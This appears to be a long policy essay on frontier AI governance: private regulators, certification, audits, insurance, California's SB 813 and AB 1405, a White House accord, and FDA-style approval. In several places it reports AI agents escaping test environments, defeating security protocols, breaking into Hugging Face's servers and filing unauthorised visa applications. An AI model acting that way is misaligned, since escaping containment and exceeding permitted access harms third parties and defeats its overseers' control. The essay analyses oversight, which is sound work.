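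Clark and Hadfield give the example of commercial drones, whose AI an attacker may be able to fool by tampering with what the cameras see. A government might set a maximum rate of crashes from such attacks. One private regulator might then require its clients to test their software against known attacks, while another might monitor flights and ground any drone that behaved oddly. If the second method prevented more crashes at a lower cost, drone companies would move to that regulator, and the government would not have had to guess which method was better.

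The threat of losing a licence in the fourth step is supposed to stop regulators from competing to be the most lenient, since a regulator that lost its licence would lose all its clients at once. Britain regulates lawyers in a similar way. A public body, the Legal Services Board, oversees the separate regulators that set and enforce rules for solicitors, barristers and other lawyers.

The threat only works if the government can see which regulators are failing. With drones it can count crashes, but the worst outcomes of frontier AI are rare or have never happened. Suppose a careful regulator keeps its clients' combined risk of a disaster at 0.1% a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 1%. After five years, the careful regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 95% chance. Their records will very likely look the same, although one has allowed ten times as much risk.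 The government would have to judge their methods instead, which takes expertise that the case for private regulators assumes it is short of.

Near misses might offer a way to compare private regulators. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports dozens of incidents in 2026 in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A regulator whose clients had many such escapes would stand out long before a disaster, as long as the clients reported them. Regulatory markets for frontier AI therefore depend heavily on mandatory incident reports, and the companies that have to file them are the ones with the most to lose by doing so.

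### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed voluntary certification by private bodies that government would authorize and oversee. Developers that opted in would get a safe harbour from liability when customers misused their models.

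Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital sues the developer. If an approved body had already certified that the developer's safety practices met the standard, the developer could have the claim dismissed. Otherwise, it would have to defend those practices in court. Ball prefers certification to relying on lawsuits, in which judges and juries would work out safety standards case by case and developers could not know in advance what the law required.

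A voluntary scheme avoids some of the danger of a compulsory licence. A government that can refuse a licence can keep a company out of the market for political reasons as well as safety ones. Under Ball's scheme, an uncertified developer could still release its model. Developers would also have a reason to want a competent certifier, because they could lose their protection if the state withdrew a lax certifier's licence.

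The hospital, however, is worse off. It has lost the same data whether or not the developer held a certificate, and it must bear its losses unless it can recover them from the criminal. A certificate also covers only what the certifier thought to examine, and the certifier is most likely to have missed new kinds of misuse.

A developer deciding whether to sign up will compare the cost of certification with the damages it expects to avoid. If courts seldom hold developers responsible for what their customers do, the protection is worth little and few will pay for it. A law that made developers clearly liable would make Ball's offer more attractive. His scheme is therefore less of an alternative to the courts than it seems, because few developers would join without a real threat of being held liable.

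### What an auditor would examine

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 paper on testable claims about AI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-wrote, calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to a developer's private information.

Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as unhealthy dependence on chatbots. An auditor needs documents, logs and interviews to learn whether employees can copy the weights, whether the company runs a more dangerous model internally, or whether managers overrule safety staff before a launch.

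Audits also differ in how much doubt they remove. Accountants who review a company's accounts report only that they noticed nothing wrong, while those who do a full audit test more evidence and give an opinion that the accounts are fair. AVERI's paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems and roughly matches the best current practice. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor, and it could support an international treaty. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels need more research.

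A developer might claim that only 20 employees can copy a model's weights. A light audit might compare the company's written policy with its list of authorized staff. A more thorough audit would also interview some of those staff, search the access logs for names not on the list, and have a tester try to break in. An auditor guarding against deception would have to consider that the company might have edited the logs, so it would want its own record, perhaps from the tamper-evident logs and secure enclaves that engineers are developing. The most demanding private audits therefore need the same unfinished technology as the proposals for hardware verification.

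All three auditors might report finding no problem, and a customer could easily mistake one result for another, so a certificate is of little use unless it states its level of assurance.

### How an insurer would handle the risk

Unlike an auditor, an insurer pays if its check misses something, so it has an extra reason to check carefully. Insurers have improved safety this way before. From the 1860s the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and American fire insurers helped fund the laboratory that became UL, which tests electrical products.

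An insurer sets a premium by estimating the expected loss, then adding its expenses and a margin for tying up capital. If a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of facing a $500 million claim, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. A car insurer can estimate the chance of a claim from millions of past crashes, but frontier AI has no such history. If the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss could be anywhere from $50,000 to $5 million. Audits would help narrow that range, and an insurer could charge less to a developer that had passed one.

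The insurer could then monitor the developer while the policy was in force. It could require prompt notice of incidents, repeat the tests after a major update, and raise the premium or refuse to renew if the developer's safeguards got worse. It could also make some precautions a condition of paying claims, so a developer that switched off its monitoring would risk losing its coverage.

The harder problem is that AI losses may all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $120 million. But if every business uses the same model and a single flaw causes all the losses, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is still $100 million a year, but a $10 billion loss could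 bankrupt the insurer.

Insurers usually respond to such risks by capping what they will pay or excluding the risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

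Other insurers saw a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses from errors by AI tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

These products mostly protect businesses that use AI against fairly ordinary failures, such as a chatbot promising a refund that the company does not owe. They show that insurers can price some AI risks, but offer little evidence that insurers could price a frontier developer's worst ones. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only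 a small part of the losses from a disaster.

Ball's safe harbour would also remove much of a developer's reason to buy liability insurance, because a certificate would block the lawsuits that the insurance covers. A legislature that wants insurers to oversee developers therefore has to leave those developers liable for some harms.

### SB 813: from safe harbour to a line of evidence

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, introduced in February 2025, initially resembled Ball's proposal. An early draft would have allowed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI systems. Certification could have given developers a legal presumption in their favour in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

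Legislators then revised the bill to give the state a larger role. As of January 2026, it proposed a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*, which lists an organization called Fathom as the bill's sponsor. A later draft kept the commission and let auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard" as well as state law, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators removed the commission and the advanced standard before the Senate gave the bill final approval, 37 to 0.

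Governor Newsom signed a much more limited law on 9 September 2026. It gives an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. Developers may pay IVOs market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

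The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A single sentence about lawsuits over harm from AI replaces the safe harbour. If the defendant has been audited to a standard identified under the law, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Under a presumption, the court in the hospital's lawsuit would have had to assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the hospital proved otherwise. Under the signed law, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never tested for hacking. The audit might help the hospital if the auditor had warned about the weakness and the developer had ignored it. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts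 may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. American courts already tend to treat compliance with industry standards as evidence, but not conclusive proof, of reasonable care, so the clause may not change much.

This outcome is fairer to victims than the 2025 draft, but it leaves developers with little legal incentive to volunteer. They might still buy an audit to reassure customers or insurers, or because they expect the state to require one later.

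### AB 1405: who may call themselves an auditor

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the same day. It requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluation of a model's hacking ability may therefore fall outside the definition if it is done for another purpose.

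Auditors may not assess their own work or take a job that would compromise their independence. A firm also cannot assign someone to audit a company if that person worked there in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The signed version only forbids them to seek or accept a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends.

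The rules for the report are stronger. The report must give the evidence for its results, recommend fixes for deficiencies where appropriate, and list important gaps in the auditor's access. If a developer refuses to open its logs, the report should therefore record the refusal. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct. If an auditor breaks the law, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

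Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from many of these requirements. This makes it easy for large accounting firms to enter the market, although testing whether a model can design a pathogen takes different expertise from checking a company's controls.

The auditor gives the report to the company that commissioned it. Neither law requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the state. The annual report that SB 813 requires from each IVO covers the IVO's methods, funding and governance. The registry would not be especially cheap either. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

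### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered a faster timetable. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked to defeat security protocols and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. It brought forward the deadline for the IVO criteria to 1 May 2027 and the main work on the auditor registry to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, though Mondaq's summary gives both dates for the registry. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

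The order also asked officials and outside experts to consider four stronger measures, which Random Lengths News lists:

- IVOs working inside frontier developers' labs
- verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file with the state
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test regularly
- a broader definition of the incidents that developers must report, to include losses of control such as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

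The order did not itself require a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a similar requirement, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports.

Hadfield was one of the four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Newsom released the resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", on 18 November. Its central proposal closely resembles the design she and Clark published in 2019. The state would set mandatory standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests. The IVOs would assess large developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

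The report asks the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, whereas regulatory markets would let developers hire their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member of the testing organization METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Assignment would relieve some of that pressure, but it would also remove the competition for clients that was meant to improve the tests. The state could preserve some competition by giving more work to the auditors that found the most serious problems, but it would need to be able to judge which problems were serious.

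Another proposal would partly fund a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors. If audits were voluntary, the surcharge would discourage an activity the state wants more of. Even with compulsory audits, it would give developers a reason to prefer cheap ones.

A private IVO could verify that a developer is able to turn a model off, but a state official would order the shutdown. UA.News reports that officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

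Developers would also have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. That would give the state faster reports of near misses, which a regulatory market needs. None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

### Double regulation, a California standard and audits for show

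Private checkers may add a layer of oversight without replacing one. A developer might have to satisfy an IVO, the state agency that supervises the IVO, and federal testers, and still face a jury free to disregard the audit. To limit the duplication, SB 813 directs the agency to follow existing professional standards where practicable and to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements. This should reduce paperwork, though Mondaq warns that acceptance will not be automatic and that companies will have to check for gaps.

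Some duplication is also intentional. Clark and Hadfield want government to oversee the private regulators because it would otherwise hand its powers to unelected firms. The agency would save by supervising a few auditors instead of every technical decision at every developer, but the savings may be small because the United States has only a handful of frontier developers.

The objection to a California standard is different. Developers usually sell one model across the country, so if the state made its standards mandatory, its officials would in effect set them for everyone. If other states then licensed their own auditors, a developer might need several certificates for the same model. Newsom answers that Washington has left a gap and that California's rules could become the baseline for national ones. According to the executive order, California also has 32 of the world's top 50 private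 AI companies, which gives it a better claim than most states to go first.

Clark and Hadfield's 2019 version of regulatory markets could address the problem of many certificates by having private regulators operate across borders, with licences from several governments. One thorough audit could then satisfy California, New York and perhaps a foreign country. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, so there may be demand for such a system. The governments would still have to agree on what the audit should achieve.

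The most damaging objection is that the audits will be for show. Citizen Portal reports that a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a registry without them would "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. But a financial auditor can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, and frontier AI has no equivalent yet.

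Without common standards, an auditor may have to measure a developer against its own safety framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. Readers of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, called this approach circular when he proposed auditing whole labs in 2026. One reader noted that Ball had conceded the problem and expected standards to converge with experience. Meanwhile, the reader suggested, auditors could look for times when a lab had given up something valuable for safety, such as a profitable feature or a faster training run. A lab could not create such a record just by writing a permissive framework, though the reader admitted that labs could still game the test.

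SB 813 partly addresses this problem by requiring working groups to help identify standards. Their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are meaningful, and competitors have some reason to expose each other's weak practices. But the companies also share an interest in standards that all of them can already meet.

Bauer-Kahan argued for the laws by saying the public cannot expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Under the signed laws, a developer can choose whether to be independently audited and can keep the results private. If auditors had to send regulators their unredacted findings, as the November report proposes, the state could compare different auditors' findings at the same company and see who had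 missed a problem that later caused an incident.

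## The case for self-policing under existing law

The Trump White House also wants outsiders to audit frontier developers, but it doesn't want a law that requires the audits. It wants developers to take responsibility for their own models, which Trump calls "tremendous self-policing", and it wants prosecutors, courts and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use existing law against companies that behave badly.

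Officials usually begin their case for self-policing with the race against China. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) quotes an executive order in which Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" to keep America dominant. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). In June he set up a review of models before release, but made it voluntary.

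Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, makes a safety argument for staying ahead in AI. "Being first will better enable us to address those risks," he says in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). How much this argument counts against a particular rule depends on the size of the US lead. A test that delays each release by a month is a serious drawback if Chinese developers are two months behind, but a small one if they are a year behind.

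Investors share the worry about speed. In its policy newsletter, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) calls innovation versus safety one of Washington's "false choices". The firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and largely leave model development alone. General laws also remain useful as technology changes. Congress banned deceptive business practices in 1938, and the ban covers chatbots without amendment.

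### Rules as a moat

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. On 15 September 2026, he said that companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a waiver from antitrust law so that rival labs could discuss slowing down. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made much the same complaint as Ferguson.

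A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits, lawyers and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%.

The argument is much weaker against a law that covers only frontier models. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $138 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The same $10 million would add about 7% to that cost.

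Private arrangements can also protect large companies from competition. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the leading AI companies in August 2026 to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models, and annoyed smaller labs by not publishing it. Even a company willing to bear the expense of a burdensome public rule can't comply with one it hasn't seen.

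### The White House Accord, layer by layer

On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord sets out four layers of checks. To see how they should work together, suppose an AI agent in a security test finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

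1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for hacking by the models themselves. A monitor should notice the agent's outside connection and cut it off.
2. **An internal team.** Employees check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. They would find out why the isolation failed.
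3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An outsider assesses independently whether the controls work. It might stage a similar escape to see if the monitor catches it.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensure that the company fixes what they found. If managers wanted to launch before the repair was finished, these directors could stop them.

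National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and other regulated businesses have used this structure for years. The last layer, the directors, matters most because engineers and auditors can find a flaw but usually can't postpone a launch. Yet the signatories did not agree on what the directors must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

They also set no penalty for breaking the accord and assigned no agency to supervise it. The accord doesn't specify qualifications for auditors or require their findings to be published or sent to the government. If the board ignored the report on the escaped agent, the public might never learn that an agent had escaped.

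Endorsing outside evaluators was still a concession for this administration. Sacks had dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience", according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). The people at the signing disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text leaves room for Amodei's reading, since it includes a line that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

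That line worries people who share Ferguson's suspicion of moats. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that the signatories already have all four layers in place. If Congress later copied the accord, the signatories would have written their own rules, and smaller developers would have to build the same layers from scratch.

### The December milestones

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when administration officials met the companies to discuss carrying it out. Reuters reports the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

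- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company whether it has an auditor, and a general statement about robust controls will not answer the question. But the auditor may start work a month before the standards exist, and the standards are internal, so each company may end up choosing what its auditor measures. The accord is least firm in its promise about the board, the only layer with power over managers.

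### Who would enforce existing law

The FTC's investigation became public the day after the signing. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI agents. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers at Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expect it to compel documents and testimony from executives, which no one has the power to do under a voluntary accord.

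On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he had just ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Clayton leads it alongside Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who now runs the government's personnel office. The group has 120 days to recommend what role Washington should play in overseeing AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the accord's last deadline.

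Kupor told an interviewer that the Force would focus mainly on setting standards for developers based on existing criminal and civil law, and less on assessing what frontier models can do. He also said it would check how companies carry out the accord, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. The Justice Department set up its own task force in November, but its announcement focused on foreign states, criminal gangs and fraudsters who might abuse American AI, and much less on the developers.

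Clayton has gone further than the White House's general position. After Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing, he told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He is also considering mandatory incident reports. Unless the Force finds an existing law that lets the government demand them, requiring these reports would be the kind of new regulation the administration says it doesn't need.

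### What existing law can reach before harm

The FTC can act against a deceptive claim before anyone gets hurt. If a developer advertises that its test environments are sealed and knows they are not, the agency does not have to wait for an agent to escape. The FTC Act also covers unfair practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, so in principle the agency could challenge careless testing even if the developer had promised nothing.

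Ferguson's FTC has avoided cases based on what might happen. In 2024 the agency settled with Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, though the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted one. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the settlement on its own initiative, according to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he said in August 2026 that the agency had stopped pursuing AI applications merely because they had a "potentially illegal" use. That restraint protects useful products from speculative lawsuits, but it is harder to defend for a frontier model, where the first proven harm could be very large.

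Criminal law has a different gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who break into computers intentionally or knowingly. It plainly covers an engineer who orders an agent to attack a hospital. But if the agent attacks the hospital on its own during a test, the developer can say it didn't know that would happen. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* calls for a federal court to examine this possible loophole. The hospital might sue, but only after suffering losses.

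Existing law can sometimes take a model out of use, as happened in June after the Commerce Department's order on two Anthropic models. But that order only restricted who could use them. A developer can still train a dangerous model and test it badly without lying or intending a crime, and federal law provides no routine way to intervene until something goes wrong.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach some of the White House's conclusions for different reasons. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. Its methods may improve quickly, but businesses still have to build products with it and reorganize their work around them, which takes decades. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign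 their factories first.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, existing institutions have time to adapt. They would therefore focus on *resilience*, society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They fear that drastic controls designed for a superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

They disagree with the White House about what existing institutions need. They treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a major goal of policy, and so ask for more transparency from developers and more expertise in government. The slow spread of AI makes them optimistic, but they attribute some of that slowness to regulators. Hospitals, for example, adopt AI cautiously partly because the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. A government that cited the slow spread of AI as a reason for calm would therefore undermine its own argument by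 weakening its regulators. When a new danger appears, they want new rules, such as the circuit breakers that markets adopted after automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010.

The claim that AI's risks lie mainly in its deployment is harder to defend after the events of 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A defender could call the attack an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, such as better isolation and faster patching, but someone outside the company would still have to find out about it.

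### What a pledge is worth

Critics of the accord object mainly that it leaves companies' incentives unchanged, since a company gains as much as before from launching ahead of its rivals. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, is by a former official who negotiated binding agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. It argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", the words on which the accord's four layers rest, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The accord also leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined.

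Defenders can reply that regulators and investors may be able to act when a company breaks a public promise. A company that falsely claims to have an independent auditor may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC polices such deception. If the company is publicly traded, investors misled by the claim may also be able to sue. The board committee adds pressure because its reports record what the directors knew. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings.

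The accord's wording supports this reply more than the CFIUS veteran acknowledges. Near the end, the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The December dates are even firmer. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in September, which would give many more investors a reason to read its safety claims closely.

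But all of these remedies depend on someone learning the truth, and the companies can keep their audits private. The FTC can demand the reports, but its chairman opposes burdensome rules and may choose not to. Shareholders will often find out only after an accident has brought down the share price. The remedies are also aimed at dishonesty and neglect, and a company could release a flawed model without either. Because the accord sets no deadline for fixing flaws, the company could hire a good auditor, give the board an accurate report of a serious flaw, launch the model anyway and schedule the repair for later.

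## The case for public agencies with binding powers

Under the White House accord, nobody outside the company could stop that launch. Supporters of public agencies think a government body must have that power. They argue that the people at risk never agreed to take that risk, and that only the state can force a company to hand over documents or hold back a model. A public agency also has to answer to voters and judges for how it uses its powers.

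The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates the problem of consent. OpenAI was testing its own agents, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. A customer who dislikes a model's terms can go elsewhere, but Hugging Face had no such choice, and neither would people infected with a disease designed with a model's help. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, writes that the public has to deal with AI "often without their consent and consultation". Developers can't ask everyone for permission, so supporters treat a law passed by an elected legislature as the best available substitute.

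Taken literally, the consent argument would forbid too much, including driving, which puts strangers at risk without their consent. Patients waiting for a drug that AI might help discover have not consented to a delay either. The argument works better as a case for who should set the limit. Voters can remove a government over a decision that goes wrong, but they can't remove a developer's managers, who profit from a launch. This case is weaker across borders, because patients at a German hospital have no vote in the United States, where many of the leading models come from.

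### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a harm that falls on someone outside a transaction an *externality*. Suppose a developer could test a model for another month. The delay would cost it $500 million in sales and cut the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage from 0.2% to 0.1%. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society (0.1% of $1 trillion), so the delay is worthwhile unless customers would lose more than $500 million by waiting. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders can't lose more than that in the disaster, so the reduction is worth at most $100 million to them. A manager who believed these figures and put the shareholders first would launch now.

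Competition makes this worse. Most of the $500 million might come from customers who would leave for a rival that launched first. If a rule made both companies wait, neither would lose those customers to the other, and the month's delay might cost each company only $50 million. Waiting would then be worth it even for the shareholders.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also said that tough global competition could push companies to sell products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She suspected some of the industry's warnings were marketing, but thought a company that calls its own system very dangerous should keep it off the market.

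The economic argument depends heavily on numbers nobody has. A month of extra testing might cut the risk by much more than a tenth of a percentage point, or by nothing, and an agency would have to guess too. If the rule did not bind a Chinese rival, most of the $500 million loss would return. Useful products also have benefits their makers can't charge for, such as a scientific discovery that other companies build on, so an agency that counted only the disasters would delay too many models.

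### The range of powers

An agency's powers can range from keeping a list of models to vetoing them. The table lists these powers from weakest to strongest and compares them with the European Union's AI Act. The Act has special rules for models with *systemic risk*, its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

| Power | What the developer has to do | EU rules for general-purpose models |
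|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the agency that the model exists | Notice of models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Disclosure | Hand over or publish documents | Technical documentation and a public summary of the training data |
| Incident reporting | Tell the agency when something goes wrong | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk |
| Mandatory testing | Run tests, or let others run them | Tests by the developer; the Commission can also run its own |
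| Corrective orders | Fix, restrict or withdraw the model | The Commission can order any of these |
| Approval before release | Wait until the agency agrees | None |

The weaker powers are cheap and mostly supply information. An agency can use a register to identify which developers to question, but the documents it then receives are the developers' own accounts. Testing gives the agency its own evidence, but that evidence is of limited use if the agency can't order anyone to act on the results.

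The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to a talk by Rob Reich, a Stanford philosopher who worked there until January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) says these agreements suited the companies, which could claim that they weren't assessing their own models and might be better protected if something went wrong. He often worried that people would mistake the tests for a certificate of safety, although the tests covered only a few specific dangers.

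A compulsory waiting period would fall between testing and approval. Shortly before EU ministers met on 1 December 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a 60- to 90-day pause after training to check each new model, according to Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026). Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait before using new models. A pause gives an agency time to examine a model, but the developer can release it when the pause ends, even if the agency is still unsure.

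### Approval, as drug regulators do it

Under approval regulation, a model cannot go on the market until an agency approves it. The best-known example is how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs.

1. **The company carries the burden of proof.** It can't sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market.
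2. **It runs trials in stages.** After laboratory and animal tests, the company needs the FDA's clearance to try the drug on people. The first phase usually has 20 to 100 volunteers, the second up to several hundred patients, and the third 300 to 3,000. Bad results at one stage can end the trials before more people take the drug.
3. **The agency decides.** FDA scientists review the data and approve the drug, or tell the company what is missing.
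4. **Surveillance continues afterwards.** The company reports side effects, and the FDA can require new warnings or withdraw its approval.

A frontier developer could similarly test a model in isolation, then give it to 50 vetted security researchers, then to a few thousand customers, and only then apply for a general release. Developers already release some models in stages, but they decide for themselves when to move to the next stage.

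It matters whether a company can go ahead when the agency does not respond. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a drug in the United States took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer who doubted the safety of the sedative thalidomide, had to keep declaring its application incomplete to prevent it from taking effect automatically. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a company could sell a new drug.

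Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, would return to the older rule by requiring a federal licence for every frontier model. Approved independent auditors would check each model for cyber and biological dangers and for loss of control, against standards from a neutral technical body. If the agency had not decided within a set time after the developer submitted the audit, the model would count as approved, as in the review of company mergers. This would protect developers from indefinite delay, but an overworked agency would approve models by default. In merger review, officials can extend the deadline by demanding more information, and an AI agency would need at least that power.

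### Where the comparison with drugs fails

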